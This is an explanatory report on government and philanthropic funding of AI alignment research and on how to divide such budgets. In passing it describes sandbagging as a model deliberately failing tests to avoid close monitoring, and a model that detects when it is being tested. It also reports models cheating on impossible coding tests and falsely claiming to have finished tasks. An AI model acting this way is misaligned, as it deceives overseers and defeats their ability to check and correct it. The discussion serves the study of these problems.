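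- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Existing ones produce good models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The behaviour of the Stanford optimiser follows a known probability distribution, and the researchers will test whether this makes it possible to steer training towards better-aligned models.
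- Dirk Bergemann of Yale University and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems.

LawZero is attempting a new method, the economists are doing theory, and the Stanford project is doing some of both. None of the three mainly refines existing methods. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another mathematical project, led by the engineering professor Ben Van Roy.

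Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, which is a potential conflict of interest. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board, not the advisers, assessed the proposals. Still, such overlaps will keep occurring in a field with so few senior people, and a funder that wants the public's trust should explain how it deals with them.

### The first published results

A little over six months after ministers announced the grants, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) released a theoretical result in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They study how to get good behaviour from an AI when its owner knows neither what the AI wants nor what it can do. Mechanism design is the part of economics that looks for rules that give people an interest in telling the truth and doing as they are asked. For example, an auctioneer can choose rules that make honest bidding the best strategy.

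Unlike bidders, AI systems can hide abilities but can't fake them, because faking one would require solving problems that are beyond them. A developer therefore only needs to discourage models from hiding what they can do. Suppose a developer plans to monitor strong models closely and weak ones lightly, and that models prefer light monitoring. A strong model then has a reason to fail its tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To prevent this, the developer has to make revealing an ability at least as attractive as hiding it, perhaps by letting models that reveal it do more of what they want.

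Bergemann and colleagues use this one-sidedness to derive a version of a classic theorem, the revelation principle. Roughly, if any set of rules can achieve some outcome, so can a set under which the AI reports honestly and follows instructions. A designer can therefore consider only rules of this kind without missing anything better. They also work out when an owner can keep several AIs in check by asking each what it believes about the others.

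All this assumes that an AI has fairly stable preferences and responds to incentives, and it isn't obvious what a developer could offer a model as a reward. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its applications are, by its own description, stylised examples. It gives researchers a precise way to think about sandbagging, but developers can't yet use it to catch a model doing it. Andrew Koh, one of its authors, also works at Google DeepMind, which might help the ideas reach a developer.

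The project also helped to pay for an experimental paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), together with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Midtraining comes between a model's general training on huge amounts of text and its final training as an assistant. Developers can use it to teach a model how a well-behaved AI should act. OpenAI and Anthropic had published closely related research earlier in 2026, so this grant seems to have supported outside scrutiny of a company technique rather than the development of a new one. The researchers also used AI, under supervision, to generate ideas and run experiments, so the money probably went further than it would have a few years earlier.

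Two papers are far too few to judge 60 projects by, especially since quick results tend to come from people who were already working on the question. Neither paper meets the test for a breakthrough yet.

### AISI's smaller grants

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, was about how society copes with AI. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 300 teams applied, and over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel assessed these, and AISI chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000. The projects cover subjects such as AI in judicial decisions, safety in high-hazard industries and training for union members. A few are more technical, such as an Imperial College London team's work on ways to run AI models without exposing confidential data. Most of these projects could improve how regulators and employers handle AI, but they aren't attempts to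 find new ways of making models safe.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to the technical work. It offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AISI's priorities. AISI aims to answer first applications within eight to ten weeks, which is quick for a government. The grants are too small for experiments that need a lot of computing power.

### From AISI to Resolution

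The UK government announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026 and promised that a second round would open in the summer. In March, AISI still expected a second round, according to its website. By August, it was telling visitors to the site that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason in its notice, but several of the people who ran the project had left or were leaving. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a small non-profit, to start a research organisation called Resolution. It will be based mainly in Berkeley, California, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The departures may well have made a second round harder to run. Some grantees may also have lost the AISI researcher who was helping guide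 their project.

Resolution's founders believe AI far beyond human ability may arrive within a few years. They think AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear and will not be able to tell in advance whether such a system is safe. Resolution aims for more confidence by combining theory with experiments. For example, its researchers hope to prove that certain ways of training an AI, such as debate, would make unsafe behaviour very rare given enough training and data, under assumptions that real systems only partly meet. They admit that each of their approaches could fail.

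The founders favour one large organisation partly for speed. Researchers in separate groups might exchange ideas every six months, or about six times in three years, while people in the same building can do so every day. The founders also expect to need strong security before companies will let them use unreleased models, and a lot of computing power to automate parts of their research. One large organisation can afford both more easily than a dozen small ones.

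They considered joining an AI company, which would have given them models, security and a view of how it trains its systems. They decided against it because they think safety teams at companies have converged on too few approaches, and because they want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment turns out to be harder than people hope. They don't say that AISI was a bad place to work, so their reasons are better evidence of what they think research now needs than of any government failing.

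According to Resolution, Coefficient Giving agreed within six weeks of the first conversation to provide $160 million. AISI took 29 weeks from launching its competition to announcing the winners. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The certain part alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

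The comparison is unfair to AISI, because Coefficient Giving was judging one proposal from people with long records in a field it knew well, while AISI had to compare more than 800, many from people new to the subject, and justify its choices to the taxpayer. A funder can move quickly if it backs only people it already knows. But if the founders are right about the timing, the extra months matter, and a government that wants to keep such people needs a faster way to make large decisions.

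### What academic grants can still do

Resolution contrasts its planned work with research "at academic speed", and its founders have an obvious interest in doing so. But they also give some of the best arguments for academic grants. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and its founders worry that it will make things harder for young researchers by recruiting the experienced people who might have taught them. They would like someone to create more posts for newcomers with their own ideas. Universities are the obvious place for these posts, and grants are the usual way to pay for them.

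Grants also reach people a philanthropy wouldn't have thought to approach. Bergemann and Morris are prominent economists, not alignment researchers, and an open call brought their ideas into the field. The call may also have helped Resolution, whose founders list mechanism design as an area they want to explore. If they build on the economists' work, a private organisation with far more money will be using ideas from a £27 million public programme.

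There is also a case for spreading the risk across many projects. Resolution has one chief scientist and, initially, one funder. Its founders give research directors a lot of independence to guard against uniformity, but people who share a building and a set of beliefs about the near future can still make the same mistake. Sixty scattered projects are less likely to do so, but they are also likely to be slower and to learn less from one another.

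The shortage of experienced researchers limits both approaches, and AISI has now lost out because of it. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding others, which could help a little but can't replace a public competition that 466 institutions entered.

### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada has put part of its effort into Britain's Alignment Project, whose first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Australia's government joined later. Pooling money lets a smaller country choose from hundreds of proposals without running its own competition. But it also makes it almost impossible to tell what Canada's money produced, and leaves Canada dependent on Britain to hold another round.

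The European Union pays for much of its safety research through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Singapore supports a centre at Nanyang Technological University that also serves as the country's AI safety institute. Both combine safety with broader work on trustworthy AI, so, as with NSF's general grants, anyone counting their safety results would first have to decide which projects to include.

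## Dividing a budget among new methods, refinement and theory

After choosing a type of grant, a funder must still decide how much to spend on new methods, refinement and theory. Experts have ranked dozens of safety topics, but the main surveys and roadmaps don't divide research this way, so funders have to infer a split from advice on slightly different questions.

### What the surveys and roadmaps recommend

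The most direct attempt to rank topics is the *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written leading papers in each area, and 53 took part. They could rate any of 105 research areas, but IAPS encouraged them to stick to those they knew. They scored two statements about each area from 1 to 5: that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. IAPS multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas.

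Practical work did best in the IAPS ranking. Nine of the top 15 areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. But eight of the top 15 had ratings from no more than four people each. The top area, forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow, had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5. If one of those had been a 3, it would have fallen to sixth. IAPS left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them.

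The survey is a poor guide to funding theory because it asked what $10 million could achieve in two years, which is a short time for theoretical work. One theoretical problem, how to get a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers, scored 4.25 for importance but only 3.25 for what the money could achieve. Respondents also disagreed more about some theoretical areas, and about how to build safety mechanisms, than about evaluation. IAPS was encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both measures, but they were mostly rating fields they had chosen to work in.

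The Singapore government instead gathered experts to agree on a list of research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the latest version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A similar number from 11 countries had worked on the first, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). For each version, the organisers circulated a draft and revised it in search of broad agreement rather than holding a vote, so a reader can't tell how many people objected to a priority. The 2026 priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI.

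The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, mainly summarizes evidence. It reports that safeguards are improving, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It also concludes that current techniques can't make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes uses.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, calls on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For NSF, a third would be over $230 million a year, about 23 times what it and its partners planned to spend annually on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The paper estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, which supports spending more, but it gives no calculation to show that a third would be better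 than a tenth or a half.

Their paper is more helpful on how to divide a safety budget. It separates problems that need breakthroughs from those where progress would help governments manage risk or limit the damage when safety measures fail. The first group includes overseeing models that can give false but convincing answers, and the second includes testing for dangerous abilities. Roughly, the first group needs new methods, while refining existing ones could help considerably with the second.

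These three documents agree partly because the same people worked on them, so a funder shouldn't treat them as independent opinions. Seven of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore steering committee had co-written the call for a third. One of the seven, Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the Singapore draft drew on.

### What expert opinion cannot show

Advice on how to divide a budget can depend on which experts are asked. In 2026 CaML, a group that works on making AI compassionate, asked whether deceptive AI systems could hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. 84% of online voters said yes, while a panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split. If the online voters are right, interpretability is a worse investment than its popularity suggests. But the voters were self-selected, and CaML admits that its panel was unusually interested in animal welfare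 and extreme suffering.

Experts may also be better at predicting their colleagues' views than at predicting which research will succeed. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* describes an older survey of about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were good at predicting which approaches the others favoured. Yet they generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment and was not covering enough of the plausible approaches. Funders would learn more from whether highly rated areas later produced better results, but these surveys are too recent to show that.

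A survey in which people rate a list of research areas can't include a method that nobody has thought of yet, so its ranking will tend to favour refinement. IAPS did ask what was missing from its list, but its ranking covers only the areas already on it.

IAPS asked what extra money would achieve, but university researchers may not know what AI companies are doing in private, so they could easily give a high rating to work that a company is about to finish.

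Expert surveys are still useful for finding neglected problems and for warning a funder that an area needs more than $10 million. They would be more useful if funders asked the experts for checkable predictions, such as the chance that a developer will use a given project's results within three years.

### The case for new methods

The best reason to pay for new methods is that some existing ones are failing in ways that refinement may not fix. Casper and colleagues report that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo, which tests AI models, concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Running many more of the same tests wouldn't help much if the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Researchers may need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the model.

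One successful new method could also justify a programme in which most projects fail, as in the 60-project calculation.

A new method helps only if developers use it, and they already neglect some that work. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argue that developers also need stronger incentives to adopt good practices. If adoption is the main obstacle, a funder could pay for a very good method that developers then neglect too.

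This objection is strong for today's harms but weaker for future ones. Better incentives can make a company install an existing filter, but they can't make it use a reliable test for hidden aims when no such test exists.

### The case for refinement

Refinement is the safest choice for a funder who wants results soon, because the starting method already works and the funder can set a target and check whether the researchers met it. Refinement can also bring an existing method into use. For abusive images, Casper and colleagues consider the science fairly mature and say the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. The last is a particular problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

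Small improvements can also compound when developers combine safeguards. Suppose three filters each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three, and halving each filter's failure rate reduces that to one in 8,000. Real filters do worse because they often share weaknesses and attackers look for requests that get past all of them.

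However, companies would refine many existing safety methods without grants, especially those that improve their products, and they have better access to their own models. Refinement can also make a method look better on today's models without making it more likely to work on stronger ones, which could give developers false confidence.

Public money is best spent on refinements that companies have little reason to make. A university could, for example, test one company's safeguard on several rivals' models, or make a safeguard harder to remove from an open-weight model after release.

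### The case for theory

Theory may be the only way to learn about some failures before they happen. Developers can't safely release a very powerful AI to see whether it tries to escape human control. They can test weaker models, but they need a reason to think the results will still hold for stronger ones. A good theory would let them predict when that is true.

Theory is also cheap, and companies have less reason to fund it. At the Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000, £7 million would fund about 16 theoretical projects.

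Theory has so far had little influence on how companies build frontier models. Resolution, whose founders are investing heavily in theory, says that none of the existing non-profits working on it has changed how deep learning works at the frontier. Mathematicians can prove that some simple learning algorithms will become safe enough with sufficient training, but they have no such proofs for neural networks. Resolution hopes to bring real training closer to the assumptions that its proofs will need. This could produce useful advice even if the proofs never strictly apply, but the gap between real training and those assumptions could also turn out to be too wide.

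A funder can ask theorists to say what a developer should do differently if the theory succeeds. This is fairer than asking for a working product, and it would exclude proposals that have little to do with safety.

### Terms to suit each kind of work

The terms below are based on the studies of grant design where those are relevant and otherwise on judgement, because nobody has tested these terms on AI safety research.

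| | New methods | Refinement | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of award | Three years, with a decisive experiment in the first | Six to twelve months | Three to five years, or one year for a newcomer to try the field |
| Way of choosing | Call on a broadly described problem. Reviewers reject unsound proposals, then a lottery picks among the rest | Call with a specific target and a ranking by experts, or a prize if the target is easy to check | Small panel that includes specialists in the applicant's own discipline and gives weight to past work |
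| Computing power | A little at first, and much more if the method works on small models | A large share of the grant from the start, with access to current frontier models | Very little, mainly for AI that helps with proofs |
| When to stop | The decisive experiment fails, or a simpler technique does as well | The team meets the target or misses it twice, or a company releases something equivalent | After two or three years, nobody can explain how the assumptions relate to real models |

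When a new method fails, the funder should stop work on it but keep paying the researcher for the rest of the award. A company can similarly move staff to another project. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, lowered the priority of research on sparse features after disappointing results on practical tasks. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists this among the team's work.

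Refinement needs a stricter funding rule, because a method can nearly always be improved a little more. A team that has halved the cost of a test will want to halve it again. The funder should make the team compete against other proposals for the money to do so.

A long award for theory may be wasted if very powerful AI arrives before the work is useful. Allowing the funder to end the award after two years would limit that loss, provided that reviewers consider whether the theorists have found better definitions or ruled out a tempting idea, and not just how many theorems they have proved.

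Governments may be better placed than philanthropists to offer these long awards. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the private money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. A crash in their value could therefore leave a theorist without a funder halfway through a project. Governments also change their funding priorities, but not because a company's share price has fallen.

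### An illustrative split of £100 million

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a funder can gain from knowing which kind of work is best, and lose by getting it wrong. Suppose that spending on each kind of work produces

value = a × √(money in £ millions)

where a is 3 for new methods, 2 for refinement and 1 for theory. The square root means that returns diminish, since a funder has to spend four times as much to get twice the value. This is realistic if the funder supports the best proposals first.

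To get the most value, the funder should divide the budget so that another £1 million would add the same value wherever it went. The gain from a little more money is a ÷ (2√money), so the gains are equal when the amounts are in proportion to the squares of 3, 2 and 1, which are 9, 4 and 1 and add up to 14. New methods therefore get 9/14 of the budget, or about £64 million, refinement gets about £29 million and theory gets about £7 million. The total value is about 37.4 units.

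An even split produces 34.6 units, about 7% less than the best possible. If the ranking is backwards, so that a is really 1 for new methods and 3 for theory, a funder who chose £64 million, £29 million and £7 million gets 26.7 units, about 29% less than the best possible, while an even split still loses only about 7%.

A funder who thinks there is a 25% chance that the ranking is backwards can do better than either by using the average value of a for each kind of work. The averages are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which lead to a split of £50 million, £32 million and £18 million:

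| New methods, refinement and theory (£ million) | Loss if the ranking is right | Loss if it is backwards | Average loss with a 25% chance that it is backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 29, 7 | 0% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 50, 32, 18 | 2% | 17% | 5.5% |
| 33, 33, 33 | 7% | 7% | 7.4% |

Hedging protects against a wrong ranking and gives up little if the ranking is right. Once the chance of a backwards ranking is above about 26%, even a crude equal split does better on average than a split that relies on the ranking. So few people rated each area in the IAPS survey that it would be hard to justify being much more than about 74% confident in the ranking.

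The even split also has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is the best option under the rule economists call minimax regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* applies the same rule to a regulator that must decide how an AI company divides its computing power before knowing how well safety research works. In most of the cases the paper models, fixing the share in advance leads to little loss. The loss is larger when safety research might also make AI more capable.

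Hedging loses more value if returns don't diminish. If each pound were as productive as the last, the best plan would be to spend everything on the best kind of work. An even split would then lose a third of the value, and backing the worst kind would lose two thirds. A funder hoping for a few big successes may be closer to this situation, because doubling the number of equally good projects doubles the expected number of breakthroughs. The example also treats the three kinds of work as separate, but refinement needs earlier methods to refine, which is another reason not to cut any of them to almost nothing.

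### What an early review can change

A funder can commit the £100 million in stages. Suppose it divides the first £30 million evenly among the kinds of work, and a review then reveals their true ranking. It can put the remaining £70 million into the best two and achieve a total value within about 0.1% of the highest possible.

Real reviews are less reliable. Suppose the funder begins with no idea whether the ranking is right or backwards, and the review is right 70% of the time. It then makes sense to move only some of the money, giving about £47 million to the apparent winner, £32 million to refinement and £21 million to the apparent loser. The average loss is then about 6%, hardly better than the 7% from an even split with no review. A review that is right 90% of the time would reduce the loss to under 3%.

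Reviews are likely to favour refinement because it produces results soonest. A funder could reduce this bias by asking each team at the start what it expects to know after a year, then judging the team against its answer.

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because early safety research reduces every later danger. A funder who holds back £70 million for three years may know more about how to spend it but have less time to benefit from the research. Waiting one year is probably a reasonable compromise for new methods and refinement, while theory's share stays protected until a later review.

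### When AI does some of the research

This split assumes that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that AI can do work that would once have taken teams of experts many years. Resolution cites frontier models' role in disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In the economics of AI safety, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* acknowledges that Claude derived and checked algebra and wrote simulation code under its author's direction.

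AI agents can also run safety experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2026 in which agents try to improve scores on alignment measures that people have chosen. One such measure is how much of a strong model's potential improvement over a weak model is achieved when the weak model trains it, a small-scale version of people training an AI more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 90% right with perfect training. If the strong model reaches 81% with the weak model as its teacher, it has recovered 21 of the 30 missing points, or 70%. An agent can try many training methods overnight and keep whichever raises this figure.

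When AI makes one kind of research cheaper, the best budget may give it more money, because each pound buys more. In the £100 million example, if AI lets each pound spent on refinement buy four times as much work, the value of a for refinement doubles from 2 to 4. The best split then becomes about £35 million for new methods, £62 million for refinement and £4 million for theory.

But companies can use the same AI and have more of it. If they would do most of the refinement anyway, a grant for it might add so little that *a* falls to 1. The best split would then be about £82 million, £9 million and £9 million. Automation therefore makes it even more important to know what a grant adds. A funder should probably spend less on refinements that improve products, and could spend more on useful refinements that companies neglect.

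### Why errors of judgement are hard to catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating alignment research could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to cause harm. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, which need judgement. People often get fuzzy tasks wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much larger one.

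When people train an AI on tasks like this, they reward answers that look right to them, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they can't see. An AI may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell that it is being tested for scheming.

Combining many results is another fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 0.0006%. But if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 10%. Research by copies of one model is particularly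 likely to share such errors.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Alignment researchers may not have a chance to correct an error that leads a company to release a dangerous system.

The paper is an argument about the future and doesn't measure how often automated research goes wrong in this way. It acknowledges that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. Some of the evidence is worrying, though. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. The testers could catch the cheating because these tasks had clear right answers, but they might have missed a slightly overconfident reading of an ambiguous experiment.

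Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, are nevertheless co-founders of Resolution, which relies heavily on automated research. Their answer is to combine theory with experiments, so that each can expose mistakes in the other. A proof can rule out an idea that happened to do well in a few tests, and an experiment can show that a proof's assumptions don't fit real models. Someone still has to choose the right definitions, which Resolution suggests may be the hardest part of mathematics. It doubts that current AI has the judgement of the best human researchers.

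This strengthens the case for theory, but a different kind from what a funder might have supported in 2024. Now that long proofs are getting easier to produce, funders should favour people who can decide what is worth proving and recognise when a correct proof is irrelevant.

Grants could also fund a new subject, how to check automated research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a half-finished project whose outcome is known to people but isn't in the agents' training data. Researchers could then see whether the agents reach the right conclusion. Another suggestion is to have one team of agents hide errors in a set of papers and another team look for them. Universities could do both with openly available models, whereas companies have a conflict of interest in judging their own automated research. IFP proposes incentives to move resources into making automation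 safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI, once automated AI research crosses agreed danger thresholds.

### Paying in computing power and access

Grants have mostly paid for people, but a researcher who directs 50 AI agents may spend more on computing power than on salaries. A grant that covers only salaries would leave that researcher unable to test good ideas. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, and has prepared to raise at least ten times its initial funding if its early work goes well.

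Some private funders already offer resources other than cash. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to support safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lets applicants request any combination of money, computing power and office space. This flexibility makes sense because a theorist may need a salary but little computing power, while a professor with permanent staff may need the opposite.

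Computing credits are a good deal for a company with spare capacity, since they cost it less than their listed price. They are worth less than cash to a researcher, who can use them with only that company. They also give the company some influence over what researchers study. A government could avoid this by buying computing power from several companies and letting grantees choose.

A grant alone can't give researchers access to a model that its developer hasn't released, so for research that needs one, the government would have to reach an agreement with the company before inviting proposals. The company will want to know who can use the model and how they will protect it, and small university teams may struggle to meet its requirements. The government could pay for a secure facility that many teams share, which would be cheaper than securing each laboratory. The agreement should guarantee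 that researchers can publish results the company dislikes and keep their access until they finish, because otherwise the company could end an embarrassing project by withdrawing access.
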